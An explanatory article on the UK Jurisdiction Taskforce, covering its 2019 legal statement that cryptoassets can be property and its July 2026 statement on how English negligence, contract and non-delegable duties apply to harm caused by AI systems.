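# The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce and its legal statement on liability for AI harms

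## 2018 to 2024: the Taskforce and its statements on digital assets

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is a group of judges, lawyers and technology specialists that publishes "legal statements" on new technology. Each gives the group's best answer to a question about how existing English law applies. Courts do not have to follow them. The first statement, published in November 2019, covered cryptoassets such as bitcoin, and the fourth, published in July 2026, covered liability for harm caused by artificial intelligence. Sir Geoffrey Vos chaired the group for all four. He was Master of the Rolls, the second most senior judge in England and Wales, until October 2026.

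The statements concern private law, which governs claims between people and businesses, rather than criminal law or regulation. Much of private law is common law, which judges develop case by case, rather than statute, which Parliament makes. Under the rule of precedent, a court must follow the reasoning on which a higher court decided an earlier case, but not every remark the higher judges made. A contract is an agreement that the courts will enforce. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Negligence is the tort of harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was at fault. The digital-asset statements rest mainly on property and contract law, but tort becomes more important with AI.

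### A judge in the chair of an "industry-led" body

The Taskforce belongs to LawtechUK, a programme that promotes legal technology in Britain. The Ministry of Justice funds the programme by grant, and two partners run it: CodeBase, which supports start-ups, and Legal Geek, a network of lawyers and technology enthusiasts. On its website, LawtechUK describes the Taskforce as independent and "industry-led", though "industry-led" fits the membership only loosely. The website lists ten members: three judges, two barristers, the head of the UK fintech practice at the law firm Linklaters, and one person each from the City of London Corporation, the Law Commission (the official body that recommends law reform), the Financial Conduct Authority (as an observer) and the technology company DocuSign.

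The list is also out of date. It names Vos as Master of the Rolls, but he retired at the end of October 2026, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's news page *Sir Geoffrey Vos*, and Sir Colin Birss succeeded him. It places Sir Antony Zacaroli in the High Court, but he now sits in the Court of Appeal. It also lists Sarah Green at the Law Commission, where Solène Rowan now holds the post.

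The government, the judiciary and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, set up the LawTech Delivery Panel, as Akin Gump explained in *Landmark Legal Statement on Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts* (2019). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce was one of the panel's six taskforces. A senior judge, Vos, then Chancellor of the High Court, chaired it because the judiciary had helped to create the panel.

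Sources disagree about when the Taskforce was founded. LawtechUK gives 2020, and the barristers' chambers 5RB repeated that date in *Liability for AI harms legal statement published*. Vos (2025), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls to the LawTech UK Conference*, dates both the Taskforce and its parent panel to 2018. The Taskforce cannot have been founded in 2020, because it opened a public consultation on 9 May 2019 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2019). The better date is 2018, and 2020 may be when the parent panel took the LawtechUK name.

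### How the Taskforce makes a legal statement

The Taskforce starts with a legal doubt that is holding back a market. In 2019, it was unclear whether English law would recognise cryptoassets as property and enforce contracts written in computer code. The Taskforce drew up a list of questions on this, invited comments until 21 June and held a public meeting in London on 4 June. Academics, technologists, businesses and lawyers sent more than 140 written responses. The consultation was mainly meant to check that the Taskforce was asking the right questions. Most respondents thought it was, and only a few offered answers.

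The barristers Lawrence Akka, David Quest, Matthew Lavy and Sam Goodman then wrote the answers. The Taskforce also took advice from 29 specialist consultees, including the Bank of England, the Treasury and the London Stock Exchange, according to Simmons & Simmons' *What is the legal status of cryptoassets and smart contracts?* (2019). The Taskforce published the finished *Legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts* (2019) on 18 November.

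Vos told the launch audience that the drafters had written what they believed the law was, "not what they would like the law to be", the Law Gazette reported. He also argued that nobody can sensibly regulate a class of asset before knowing its legal status. The drafters therefore left out financial regulation, tax, crime, data protection and consumer protection, and they declined to advise on particular facts.

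The Legal Statement gives the opinions of four respected barristers, and any judge is free to disagree with them. Vos wrote in his foreword that it was not his role as a judge, nor that of the Taskforce or its parent panel, "to endorse the contents of the Legal Statement". Some such distance was necessary because he expected some of the same questions to reach the courts, and a judge who had already endorsed the answers could hardly hear the case with an open mind. Even so, few barristers' opinions have a foreword by the Chancellor of the High Court, and Vos later described the statement less carefully. In the 2025 speech he said that it "made clear that cryptoassets were property in English law", although it had only given the barristers' opinion that they were.

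### Why a bitcoin can be property

A cryptoasset typically consists of two pieces of data. One is public and records details such as the asset's value and history. The other is the private key, a secret number the holder uses to authorise transfers. A ledger shared across a network records every transfer, so that nobody can spend the same coin twice. In a system like Bitcoin, no company controls the ledger and the users have no contract with one another. They follow the rules because other users will reject any transaction that breaks them.

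Property status matters most in cases such as insolvency and theft, because a property right can be enforced against anyone, whereas a personal right, such as a debt, can be enforced only against the person who owes it. Owners generally come ahead of ordinary creditors in an insolvency, and they can pursue what a thief has taken.

No statute or case defines property for all purposes. The Legal Statement on Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts therefore starts from Lord Wilberforce's criteria in *National Provincial Bank v Ainsworth* (1965): the right must be definable, third parties must be able to identify it and take it over, and it must have some permanence or stability. The public data define and identify a coin, the private key gives its holder exclusive control, and users routinely transfer coins. Permanence needed more argument, because the Bitcoin network may still revise the latest six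 blocks of transactions, about an hour's worth, and a disagreement over the rules can split a system in two. The statement concludes that an established system with many users is stable enough, given that conventional assets also decay or go missing.

The statement then considered whether anything might disqualify a cryptoasset from being property despite these features. One possible objection was that a cryptoasset is only information, which English courts have been reluctant to treat as property because a person can give it away and still have it. The statement replied that the value of a coin lies in what the data allow the holder to do. A Bitcoin private key is a random 256-bit number of no interest in itself, and the ledger prevents two people from both spending the coin that the key controls. The statement accepted that the key alone, like a password, is information and so not property.

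The more serious objection came from an old classification. English law traditionally divides personal property, broadly everything except land, into things in possession, which a person can physically hold, and things in action, which are rights enforced by suing, such as debts. A bitcoin seems to be neither, because nobody can hold one and Bitcoin's users owe each other no legal obligations, so there is nobody to sue. In *Colonial Bank v Whinney* (1885) Lord Justice Fry said that there is no third category, and if that is a rule, a bitcoin is not property.

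The statement examined what the case had decided. A borrower had deposited shares as security for a loan and then gone bankrupt, and the bank and the trustee in bankruptcy both claimed them. Both sides agreed that the shares were property but disagreed about whether they were "things in action" within the Bankruptcy Act 1883, which would keep them out of the bankrupt's estate. Fry's remark about a third category was therefore not part of the reasoning that binds later courts. Fry and the House of Lords, which upheld his view on appeal, had also used "thing in action" as a residual label for any property that nobody can hold. The statement treats the case as an example of judges extending an old category to cover a new asset, the company share.

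A more recent decision, *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), was harder to reconcile with the 2019 statement. The claimant asserted a lien, a right to hold on to another person's property as security, over a digital database. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Moore-Bick found it "very difficult to accept" that the common law recognises any intangible property other than things in action, apart from patents. The statement answered that the court had ruled only on certain remedies, which need a physical object, and that a database is pure information anyway. That is a fair reading, but Moore-Bick's doubt went further than the ruling, and the statement's argument was weakest on this point. In support, the statement could cite two High Court decisions that had treated a milk quota and an EU carbon emissions allowance as property, and the Patents Act 1977, under which a patent is personal property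 "without being a thing in action".

The Taskforce concluded that a cryptoasset is best seen as a third kind of property. Since nobody can possess a coin, its owner can mortgage it but cannot pledge it or deposit it like goods in a warehouse. The Taskforce also thought that each transfer on the ledger creates a new asset in the recipient's hands. The buyer of a stolen painting must normally give it back, because the thief had no title to pass on. But on this analysis, a recipient of stolen bitcoin holds an asset the victim never owned, so the victim needs some other route to recovery.

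### Why code can bind

The statement also covered smart contracts, which are agreements that software performs at least partly by itself. It pointed out that the parties may still need the law, even if the code runs regardless of what anyone promised, because systems fail and code malfunctions, and the parties will then want a judge. A contract in English law requires agreement, an intention to be legally bound, and consideration, meaning something of benefit from each side. It seldom has to take a particular form. The statement found no reason why an agreement in code could not meet all three requirements.

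In a dispute, a judge would first ask what role the parties meant the code to play. If they meant it to define their obligations, the judge would rarely find that the contract means anything other than what the code does. If they made their agreement in ordinary language and used code only to carry it out, the ordinary-language agreement governs, and one of them may be in breach if the code is faulty.

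Agreements that exist only in code are less familiar. The terms are easy to find, but a judge cannot tell from the code whether anyone intended to be bound by it, and must look at other evidence. The statement gives the example of a programmer who puts an automatic investment program on a public ledger and advertises it. A stranger who then pays in a cryptoasset forms a contract by accepting an offer made to the world. If the program were on a test platform, the programmer could probably show that they did not intend to be bound. The parties need not know each other's names, just as in an auction sale. As with other contracts, a judge can set the agreement aside for fraud or duress, or correct code that fails to reflect what the parties agreed.

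### From the statement to the statute book

A court considered the property argument within four weeks. Hackers had encrypted the computers of a Canadian company, and its English insurer paid a ransom of 109.25 bitcoins, then worth about US$950,000. Investigators traced 96 of them to an address linked to the exchange Bitfinex. The insurer asked the High Court for a proprietary injunction over those coins, which was available only if bitcoins were property. Mr Justice Bryan granted it on 13 December 2019, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020). He found that bitcoins met the *Ainsworth* criteria and adopted the Taskforce's reasoning on *Colonial Bank*. He called the analysis "compelling", according to Simmons & Simmons' *Cryptoassets are property*.

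The ruling was a qualified success for the statement. Quest and Jones, one of whom helped draft the statement, noted in *Legal Statement on Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts receives first judicial approval* that the hearing was interim and that the insurer had applied without notice to the other side. Nobody therefore argued that bitcoin was not property, and the insurer only had to show a serious issue to be tried. English judges had already been moving towards treating cryptocurrency as property. In two earlier cases, they had made orders over it on that assumption, though without full reasoning.

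Before the statement was published, a Singapore court had also treated bitcoins as property, accepting in *B2C2 v Quoine* (2019) that they could be the subject of a trust. The statement cited the decision in support, while conceding that neither party had argued otherwise. Bryan cited both the decision and the statement.

In 2019 the Taskforce asked the Law Commission whether legislation was desirable. The Commission reported in June 2023 that some digital assets, including crypto-tokens, can be property but fit neither traditional category of personal property, and it recommended a statute to confirm that a third category exists. It published a draft bill in July 2024, and the resulting Act received Royal Assent on 2 December 2025. Section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025) provides that a thing, whether or not it is digital, "is not prevented from being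 the object of personal property rights" merely because it falls outside both traditional categories.

The word "merely" limits the Act's effect. Parliament removed only the objection drawn from *Colonial Bank* and did not declare that bitcoin is property, so a litigant can still contend that a particular token is too unstable, or is nothing more than information. The courts will have to draw the boundaries of the third category and decide what rights go with it, as the Law Commission explained in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*.

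It is hard to measure how much the Taskforce contributed to this outcome. The Commission presents the Act as the product of its own recommendations and as consistent with recent case law, which includes *AA*. It also says the Act was needed because no upper court had given a definitive ruling and some uncertainty remained. The 2019 statement had persuaded a judge, but it had not by itself produced the certainty that Vos hoped for. The government evidently still valued the Taskforce's work, because on the Commission's recommendation it asked the Taskforce for non-binding guidance on what it means to "control" an asset in the third category. Zacaroli chaired the expert group that took on this work.

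### Dispute rules and two further statements

In 2021 the Taskforce published its Digital Dispute Resolution Rules, which parties can adopt in their contracts. The rules send a dispute to an arbitrator or an expert, who decides it under English law by an expedited procedure. The parties can choose to remain anonymous. The decision can also be carried out directly on the blockchain with a private key, so in principle the winner doesn't have to enforce it separately. Vos said in 2025 that the rules "have been widely adopted", but he didn't say how many contracts include them or how many disputes have been decided under them. Those numbers could be very different, because many contracts could include the rules without ever using them. Only real disputes would show whether enforcement on the blockchain works.

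The second legal statement, in February 2023, addressed whether companies can validly issue and transfer shares, debt and other securities on a blockchain under English law. The third, published in April 2024 after several exchanges and funds had collapsed, explained how English insolvency law applies to digital assets. LawtechUK promises on its website at least one legal statement a year, but the Taskforce has not kept that pace. More than three years passed between the first and second statements, and more than two between the third and the fourth, which is on AI.

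## 2025 to February 2026: why the Taskforce took up AI and how it consulted

The Taskforce turned from digital assets to AI in December 2024, when it set up a subcommittee to study whether English law gives adequate redress to people harmed by AI. The date comes from *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who heads AI advisory work at the law firm Burges Salmon and sat on the project's expert group.

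Vos (2025), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls at the LawtechUK Generative AI Event*, outlined the plan on 5 February. He expected lawsuits over the careless use of AI, or the careless failure to use it, to become one of the biggest fields of legal work. He wanted the statement to explain when someone is liable under the common law for physical or economic loss caused by AI. He also wanted it to cover professionals who use AI or fail to use it, and vicarious liability, under which one person is liable for another's wrong, as employers are for employees.

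### Vos's reasons for the project

In his speech to the LawtechUK conference on 12 March, Vos gave three reasons for a statement. The first was that other jurisdictions had started similar work and English law should not be left behind. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of US law influence judges there, had begun drafting principles on civil liability for AI in October 2024. In the EU, a proposed AI Liability Directive would have made courts presume, unless the defendant proved otherwise, that a breach of duty had led to the AI output that caused the damage.

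Vos spoke of the directive as work in progress, but the European Commission had announced its withdrawal on 11 February, a month before the speech. He gave that date himself in a Sydney lecture the following year (Vos, 2026, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*). The Taskforce's later consultation paper noted that the Commission had withdrawn the proposal and that the EU's AI Act does not deal with private law liability, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026). The argument about falling behind Europe was now much weaker, since the EU was no longer planning a special liability regime for AI.

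The second reason was domestic. Many people in Britain were calling for AI regulation and new liabilities, and Vos thought the government needed a reliable account of existing law before it considered them. He had made much the same argument for the cryptoassets statement in 2019.

Vos thought the third reason, market uncertainty, was perhaps the strongest. He said developers and users of AI did not know when they might be liable, but he cited no survey and gave no example. The Law Commission later said that such uncertainty may leave businesses unable to get insurance, so projects stall, and if harm occurs anyway, the victim may go without compensation.

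It is less clear how much of the uncertainty was about the law itself. In Sydney, Vos accepted that common lawyers might find it obvious that negligence, contract and defamation apply to AI as they do to anything else, but said that "many others" doubted it. The consultation paper likewise described truly novel legal questions as rare. In 2019 lawyers themselves had disagreed about whether a third category of property could exist, whereas this time a good part of the Taskforce's job was to reassure people outside the profession.

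### Vos and Bell on AI in the law

Vos had been urging lawyers to use AI for some time. In *What a difference a year makes*, an October speech to a legal technology conference, Vos (2025) said that AI is "just a tool", like a chain saw or a helicopter, and dangerous only in the wrong hands. He said lawyers should understand what a language model does before using it, keep private data out of public models, and check the output.

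He was more hesitant about letting AI decide cases. He said a machine could assess personal injury damages in a couple of minutes, while a claimant might wait two years for a judge. But a court is the last resort, so its mistakes are hard to undo. Machines may also never match human empathy and insight, and if judgments come from a system trained at a fixed point in time, human thinking may stop shaping the law.

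Vos took a firmer position in the Sydney lecture in August 2026. He said that lawyers and judges must embrace AI, but that courts should not impose machine-made decisions on parties who have not given informed consent. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos doubts that an AI could ever be one, though he acknowledges that some disagree. He does not object to such decisions where the parties agree to them. The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes, with a human arbitrator reviewing its draft awards.

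Vos admitted that he finds it hard to separate a decision made by a machine from one made with its help. He predicted that a judge who receives 1,000 machine recommendations will end up approving them under time pressure. That is a serious problem for his rule, because the parties might then get a machine's decision without having consented to one.

His third theme in Sydney was liability. He argued that people will have the confidence to adopt AI if they know who pays when it causes loss, and that businesses will choose a legal system that gives them a clear answer. This is plausible, but a clear rule can also discourage adoption, because a company that learns it must pay for a chatbot's mistakes may decide not to use one.

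Vos contrasted his views with those of Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, who, Vos said, had described his own approach to AI as "relatively conservative". Bell (2026), in *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, applied that phrase only to the use of generative AI "adjacent to court proceedings". His court bars its use to generate affidavits and witness statements, and experts need permission to use it in drafting their reports. Bell accepts that company directors can no longer avoid AI, but he warned them against adopting it uncritically. He cited Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automation to pursue welfare recipients for debts, and Horizon, the faulty accounting software behind the wrongful prosecution of British sub-postmasters.

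The two judges differ most clearly over "hallucinations", the false statements and invented cases that language models produce. Bell calls them a "still unsolved but very serious issue" and notes that they recently embarrassed Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the world's largest law firms. Vos considers the argument from hallucinations "entirely flawed", because a lawyer who files false material is to blame wherever it came from. That is a good answer to who is responsible, but Bell is also concerned about how often the errors happen, and blaming the lawyer afterwards does not make the tool more reliable.

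### The Law Commission's discussion paper

In July, while the Taskforce was preparing its draft, the Law Commission published *AI and the Law* (2025), a broader survey that covered criminal and public law as well as private law. Michael Workman was the lead lawyer. The Commission made no proposals, but wanted to start a discussion and identify the areas "most in need of law reform".

Much of the paper concerns autonomy, the ability of a system to pursue a goal with little or no human control. Older software followed rules a programmer had written, so the same input gave the same output. Modern systems learn from data and are harder to predict. Since an AI system is not a legal person, nobody can sue it, so an injured person has to find a human or company to hold responsible. The Commission uses the term "liability gap" for cases where no human or company can be held responsible.

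The Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers had tested it thoroughly and designed it to avoid people, and nobody can find out why it failed. In a negligence claim, the makers might say that they could not have foreseen the accident. The Commission thinks this argument would be hard to sustain, because the test is whether that sort of harm was foreseeable, however unlikely, and not whether anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism. A better defence is that the makers took all reasonable precautions, in which case they were not careless and the claim fails.

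The example leaves out the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products and might help the family, since a robot is a physical product. The Commission also cautions that a gap is not necessarily a fault in the law. People are often harmed without anyone being liable, and whether that is acceptable depends on what liability is for.

Long supply chains make it harder to find the right defendant. Suppose a diagnostic system gives a hospital patient a faulty diagnosis. The hospital bought the system from a company that had adapted another developer's general-purpose model, using data that a third firm had prepared. The hospital owes the patient a duty of care but may have used the system properly. The data firm may have had far more influence over the diagnosis, but it has never dealt with the patient, and it is unclear whether it owes the patient a duty.

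Opacity, the difficulty of explaining why a system produced a given output, has two causes. Developers keep valuable technical details secret, and even experts with full access often cannot explain what a model did. The Commission gives *State v Loomis* as an example of this secrecy. A Wisconsin court had sentenced an offender partly on the basis of a risk score from a program called COMPAS. The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, and the offender's challenge failed. An injured person suing over an AI system could face the same obstacle and a large bill for expert witnesses.

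The Commission's last option, which it called "perhaps radical", was to give some AI systems legal personality, as the law does for companies. This could fill liability gaps and might encourage innovation by separating developers from the risk. But developers could also use the AI system to avoid claims they ought to meet, and a judgment against an AI would be worth little unless the AI had money to pay it. Courts would also need a standard of care for something better than a human at some tasks and worse at others. The Commission doubted that any current system was advanced enough to justify the change.

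The Taskforce could not pursue that option because it states existing law, and its draft therefore started from the premise that liability must fall on people and companies. The Law Commission can ask whether Parliament should change such a rule, and ministers sometimes act on its answer, as they did with the digital assets Act of 2025.

The two projects nevertheless drew on the same small group of experts. Workman, by then a former Commission lawyer, and the barrister Jacob Turner both helped prepare the Taskforce's draft, according to Law Pod UK's *AI and its impact on private law, liability, causation, proximity* (2026). The Commission's paper cites Turner's book on regulating AI and a textbook co-edited by Matthew Lavy, who led the Taskforce's drafting team. The two bodies therefore corroborate each other less than they might appear to.

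### The consultation of January and February 2026

Lavy had also helped write the 2019 statement. The other drafters of the AI statement were Turner, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro and Isabel Barter, according to the page for the final text, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. They consulted an expert group of eight. Two of its members, Lawrence Akka and David Quest, had also helped draft the 2019 statement, and the others were Workman, Whittaker, Ryan Abbott, Matt Frank, Sarah Green and Peter Wills.

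The Taskforce opened the consultation on 15 January 2026, according to Henderson Chambers' *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* gives 14 January, but Henderson Chambers is the better source because McCormick practises there. The deadline was 13 February, so respondents had about a month to comment on a draft of some 90 pages.

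The draft dealt with unintentional harm. English law generally already has remedies against deliberate wrongdoers, and the Taskforce thought it would seldom matter that they had used AI. Companies in an AI supply chain mostly settle by contract who bears a loss. The harder questions therefore concern people with no relevant contract, and for them the draft relied mainly on negligence. The draft added liability without fault and false statements by chatbots to the topics Vos had announced a year earlier. It left out data protection and regulation. Whittaker records that the final statement also excludes intellectual property, competition claims, the use of AI by public authorities and the formation of contracts by AI.

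The Taskforce asked consultees whether the draft covered appropriate and useful subjects in an appropriate and useful way, whether its definition of AI was right, and whether they had any other comments. APIL's *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms under the private law* (2026), the reply of the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, reproduces the three questions in full. The draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", which CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains as covering systems with unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and limited user control. In 2019 the Taskforce had consulted on its questions before anyone wrote the answers. This time consultees could also criticise the answers, but the Taskforce did not ask them whether the law should change.

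The Taskforce held an online event on 27 January. One participant, who described the event in Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026), asked what the draft meant by a "user", since software developers normally use the word to mean an individual. The answer was that the term also covers organisations.

In its written reply, APIL welcomed the draft but wanted more detail on several subjects, especially on how claimants would prove causation and on defective software. It objected that the draft did not mention the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which deals with liability for self-driving cars. It also criticised an example in which a radiologist is negligent for not using an AI system that is extremely effective at finding tumours. APIL argued that a doctor's failure to use a new tool becomes negligent only once research has proved the tool's worth and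 professional bodies recommend it. Some of what it requested was beyond the scope of a statement of existing law, such as specially trained judges for AI cases.

The Law Society also wanted more than a description of the law. In March its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, welcomed the project but said it "needs to be easier" to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay. The Law Gazette reported his comments but did not say whether the society had formally responded to the consultation. According to 5RB, the responses affected the result, and the final text includes more than the draft on how courts might deal with problems of causation.

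By then the Taskforce had narrowed its aim. In March 2025 Vos had promised a statement written "with an eye to whether or not statutory intervention or underpinning is required", which would consider whether the law of tort "can adequately respond". Both phrases imply that the statement would assess the law as well as describe it. According to Wiggin's *AI and Legal Liability*, the Taskforce described its role in January 2026 as explaining how the existing common law is likely to apply, not proposing reforms based on policy. When the final version came out in July, Lavy told the Law Gazette, "We deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be."

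Lavy took the same position as the Taskforce had in 2019, so Vos's remark of March 2025 looks like the exception. Lavy's position also suits a body that includes judges, who may have to apply any new statute and would find it awkward to have campaigned for one. The legal statement could still show Parliament where existing law stops. When someone at the January event asked whether AI software might count as a product, the panel replied that extending strict liability to intangible products would be such a large change that Parliament would have to make it.

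## July 2026: who is responsible when AI causes harm

The Taskforce published its final statement, of about 130 pages, on 7 July 2026. It kept the draft's main conclusion that English law can already deal with most harm caused by AI without a special liability regime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the main additions concern non-delegable duties, causation, claimants who are partly to blame, and defamation. Very few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so the Taskforce mostly had to argue by analogy from older cases.

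### An autonomous technology that nobody can sue

The final text kept the draft's definition of AI as autonomous technology, along with the three features of unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and limited user control. In the draft, "autonomous" meant able to generate outputs that nobody had determined or programmed in advance, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. The definition doesn't depend on any particular design, such as machine learning or language models, as SCL noted in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). It excludes programs whose every step was written by a programmer, however complicated they are.

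Nobody can sue an AI system, so the claimant has to find a responsible person or company. The Taskforce identified candidates using a framework from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society. Whittaker lists the framework's categories as data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. Foundation model developers train general-purpose models, and application developers build products for particular uses, often on someone else's model. Enyo Law pointed out in *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) that none of these actors can see the whole chain.

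Several of the Taskforce's examples involve a radiologist or an NHS trust (the public body that runs a hospital), and they can be combined into one case. Suppose a trust buys a tool that marks suspicious areas on chest scans. An application developer built the tool on another company's foundation model. The tool marks nothing on a patient's scan and the radiologist agrees, but both have missed a tumour.

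### Contract first, then negligence

The trust and the two developers will probably have contracts with their immediate suppliers or customers, and the Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes within a supply chain. A contract can make a company liable even if it was careful. If the application developer promises a certain level of accuracy and the tool falls short, the developer has broken the contract. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), a foundation model developer might also use a contract to exclude liability for a customer's particular use of the model and make the customer responsible for testing.

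Application developers may owe their customers more than they can recover from the company that supplied the model. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls them the "squeezed middle". The Taskforce thought AI posed "no special difficulty" for contract law. That is probably right about the legal rules, but a small developer may have little power to change a large supplier's terms.

An NHS patient generally has no contract with any of them and must rely on negligence. The patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss.

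The courts will find a duty more readily for the patient's physical injury than for purely financial loss. The draft gave the example of a company that makes a bad trade because an AI system wrongly predicted a commodity price. Unless a contract covers the loss, the company needs a special relationship with the defendant, in which the defendant took on responsibility towards it. Such relationships are most likely to arise when a professional uses AI for a client or a chatbot gives someone false information.

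### What the radiologist owes the patient

A radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether or not they use AI to read the scan. It is harder to determine what a careful radiologist would have done. The Taskforce called the answer "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and expects judges to rely on expert evidence and professional guidance. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) connects this to the *Bolam* test, the usual standard in medical cases. Under that test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did and that opinion withstands logical analysis.

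Professionals are likely to be negligent if they use a tool without checking that it suits the task, without understanding it well enough, or without overseeing its output. They are also likely to be negligent if they put a client's confidential information into an insecure system. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a lawyer who uses AI to assess a client's chances of winning without telling the client is likely to be in breach. Telling the client does not excuse careless work.

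It is less clear how much oversight is enough. A radiologist who examines every scan as though the tool did not exist gains little from it, while one who trusts it will sometimes miss problems it fails to detect. The draft acknowledged that autonomous systems are hard to check. It suggested that courts might sometimes accept a limit to what professionals can reasonably do, which would clear the radiologist. It also suggested that courts might sometimes decide that professionals should not have used AI at all, which would make the radiologist liable. The outcome will therefore depend a good deal on the expert witnesses.

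If relying on the tool was reasonable, the radiologist was not negligent and the patient would have to claim against someone else. The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors, nevertheless fears that they will become a "liability sink" for AI mistakes, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. One of the society's examples is a tool that misses a lung tumour on a chest X-ray.

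### When it is negligent not to use AI

The Taskforce thinks the radiologist could also be negligent for reading the scan unaided and missing a tumour that an available tool would have found. In the final version of its example, the tool is highly effective at identifying tumours and the radiologist could have obtained it at reasonable cost, as Mills & Reeve reported in *FutureProof* (2026). In another example, an auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions, which no human could review one by one. In a third, a solicitor does not advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

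The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) had called the draft's radiologist example "overly simplistic", because in its view a tool becomes part of the required standard only once large studies and clinical guidelines support it. The Taskforce kept the example. It answers APIL with the general test already in the draft, which is whether a reasonable professional of the same rank and specialism would have used AI in that situation, judged by expert evidence and any professional guidance. That test should usually lead to the result APIL wants, because an expert would cite the studies and guidelines that APIL lists.

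The two could still disagree about a tool that plainly works but that no guideline yet recommends. The *Bolam* test would usually protect a radiologist who did what colleagues did. However, under the later case *Bolitho*, a judge can reject a common practice that has no logical basis, and Clyde & Co apply that limit to this example. An official recommendation is therefore strong evidence of the standard of care, but the law does not require one.

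The condition about cost raises a different problem, because hospital radiologists don't usually buy their own equipment. A patient might have a better claim against the trust for failing to provide the tool. A&O Shearman also think professionals should normally be free to choose their tools, and expect liability mainly where the choice could have made a major difference to the outcome.

### Why the trust may have to pay

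If the radiologist was careless, the trust is vicariously liable as their employer. Nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI, because it is not a person who can commit a tort. The draft went no further than this analysis, under which the trust would not be liable if the radiologist was careful and the tool was faulty.

The final statement added a discussion of non-delegable duties. A person who owes such a duty can give the work to someone else but remains responsible for it. These duties are rare. Employers owe one to provide a safe system of work, and hospitals owe one to their patients. The Supreme Court set out their main features in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) summarise the rule in *New tech, old law*: an organisation is liable if it outsources an integral part of what it has undertaken to do and the contractor's negligence harms the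 person the organisation was meant to protect.

The Taskforce applied this to a trust that buys a diagnostic tool. Diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide, so the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step to keep the patient safe. This may be the most useful addition to the final text for patients, because it gives them a defendant who is easy to identify and able to pay.

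However, the *Woodland* rule may not apply as widely as the example suggests. It can make an organisation liable when it is not at fault, but someone, normally the contractor, must still have been negligent. A well-tested tool might miss a tumour even though neither the trust nor the developer was careless. The patient could then lose if the courts insist on a negligent contractor, although Mishcon de Reya read the final statement as making the trust likely to be liable whenever AI causes harm that the trust had a duty to prevent. A judge might also distinguish buying a tool from hiring someone to do the trust's work.

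A trust that has paid the patient can seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The Act applies only if the developer is also liable to the patient for the same damage, so the trust would have to prove much of what the patient would have had to prove in a claim against the developer. Clyde & Co therefore stress the importance of indemnities, which are promises in the purchase contract to cover such losses.

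### What the developers owe the patient

The application developer has never dealt with the patient, but it made the tool for one purpose and knows who will suffer if it fails. In the Taskforce's view, the developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The Taskforce cited *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a Canadian case, as an example of dividing responsibility between a doctor and the supplier of a medical product.

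Proving that the developer was careless is harder when a system has learned its behaviour from data. The Taskforce expects courts to look at the data that went into the system and at how the developer tested its outputs. It cited *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the appeal in the Singapore case that had featured in its cryptoassets statement. If a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict, the claim may fail. A missed tumour is an obvious risk of a tool that looks for tumours, so the parties would argue about whether the developer could reasonably have done more to prevent it.

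The Taskforce also suggested that a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has issued updates to deal with risks of harm. A&O Shearman found this "somewhat surprising", because it seems to penalise developers for making their products safer. The supporting case is *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which a company sued software developers over an alleged theft of cryptocurrency. The Court of Appeal held it arguable that the developers owed fiduciary duties to the cryptocurrency's owners, because they controlled the software by actively correcting its bugs.

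*Tulip Trading* is weak support for the Taskforce's suggestion. The court decided only that the developers arguably owed a duty, not that they did. Also, a fiduciary duty is primarily a duty of loyalty, like a trustee's, rather than a duty to take care.

A&O Shearman doubt that the suggestion will discourage updates, because a developer that withholds them may breach a duty it turns out to owe anyway, and more people may be hurt and sue. This argument is convincing for the maker of the radiology tool, which probably owes patients a duty already. It is less convincing for a company further up the chain that has good reason to think it owes no duty, because issuing an update might create one.

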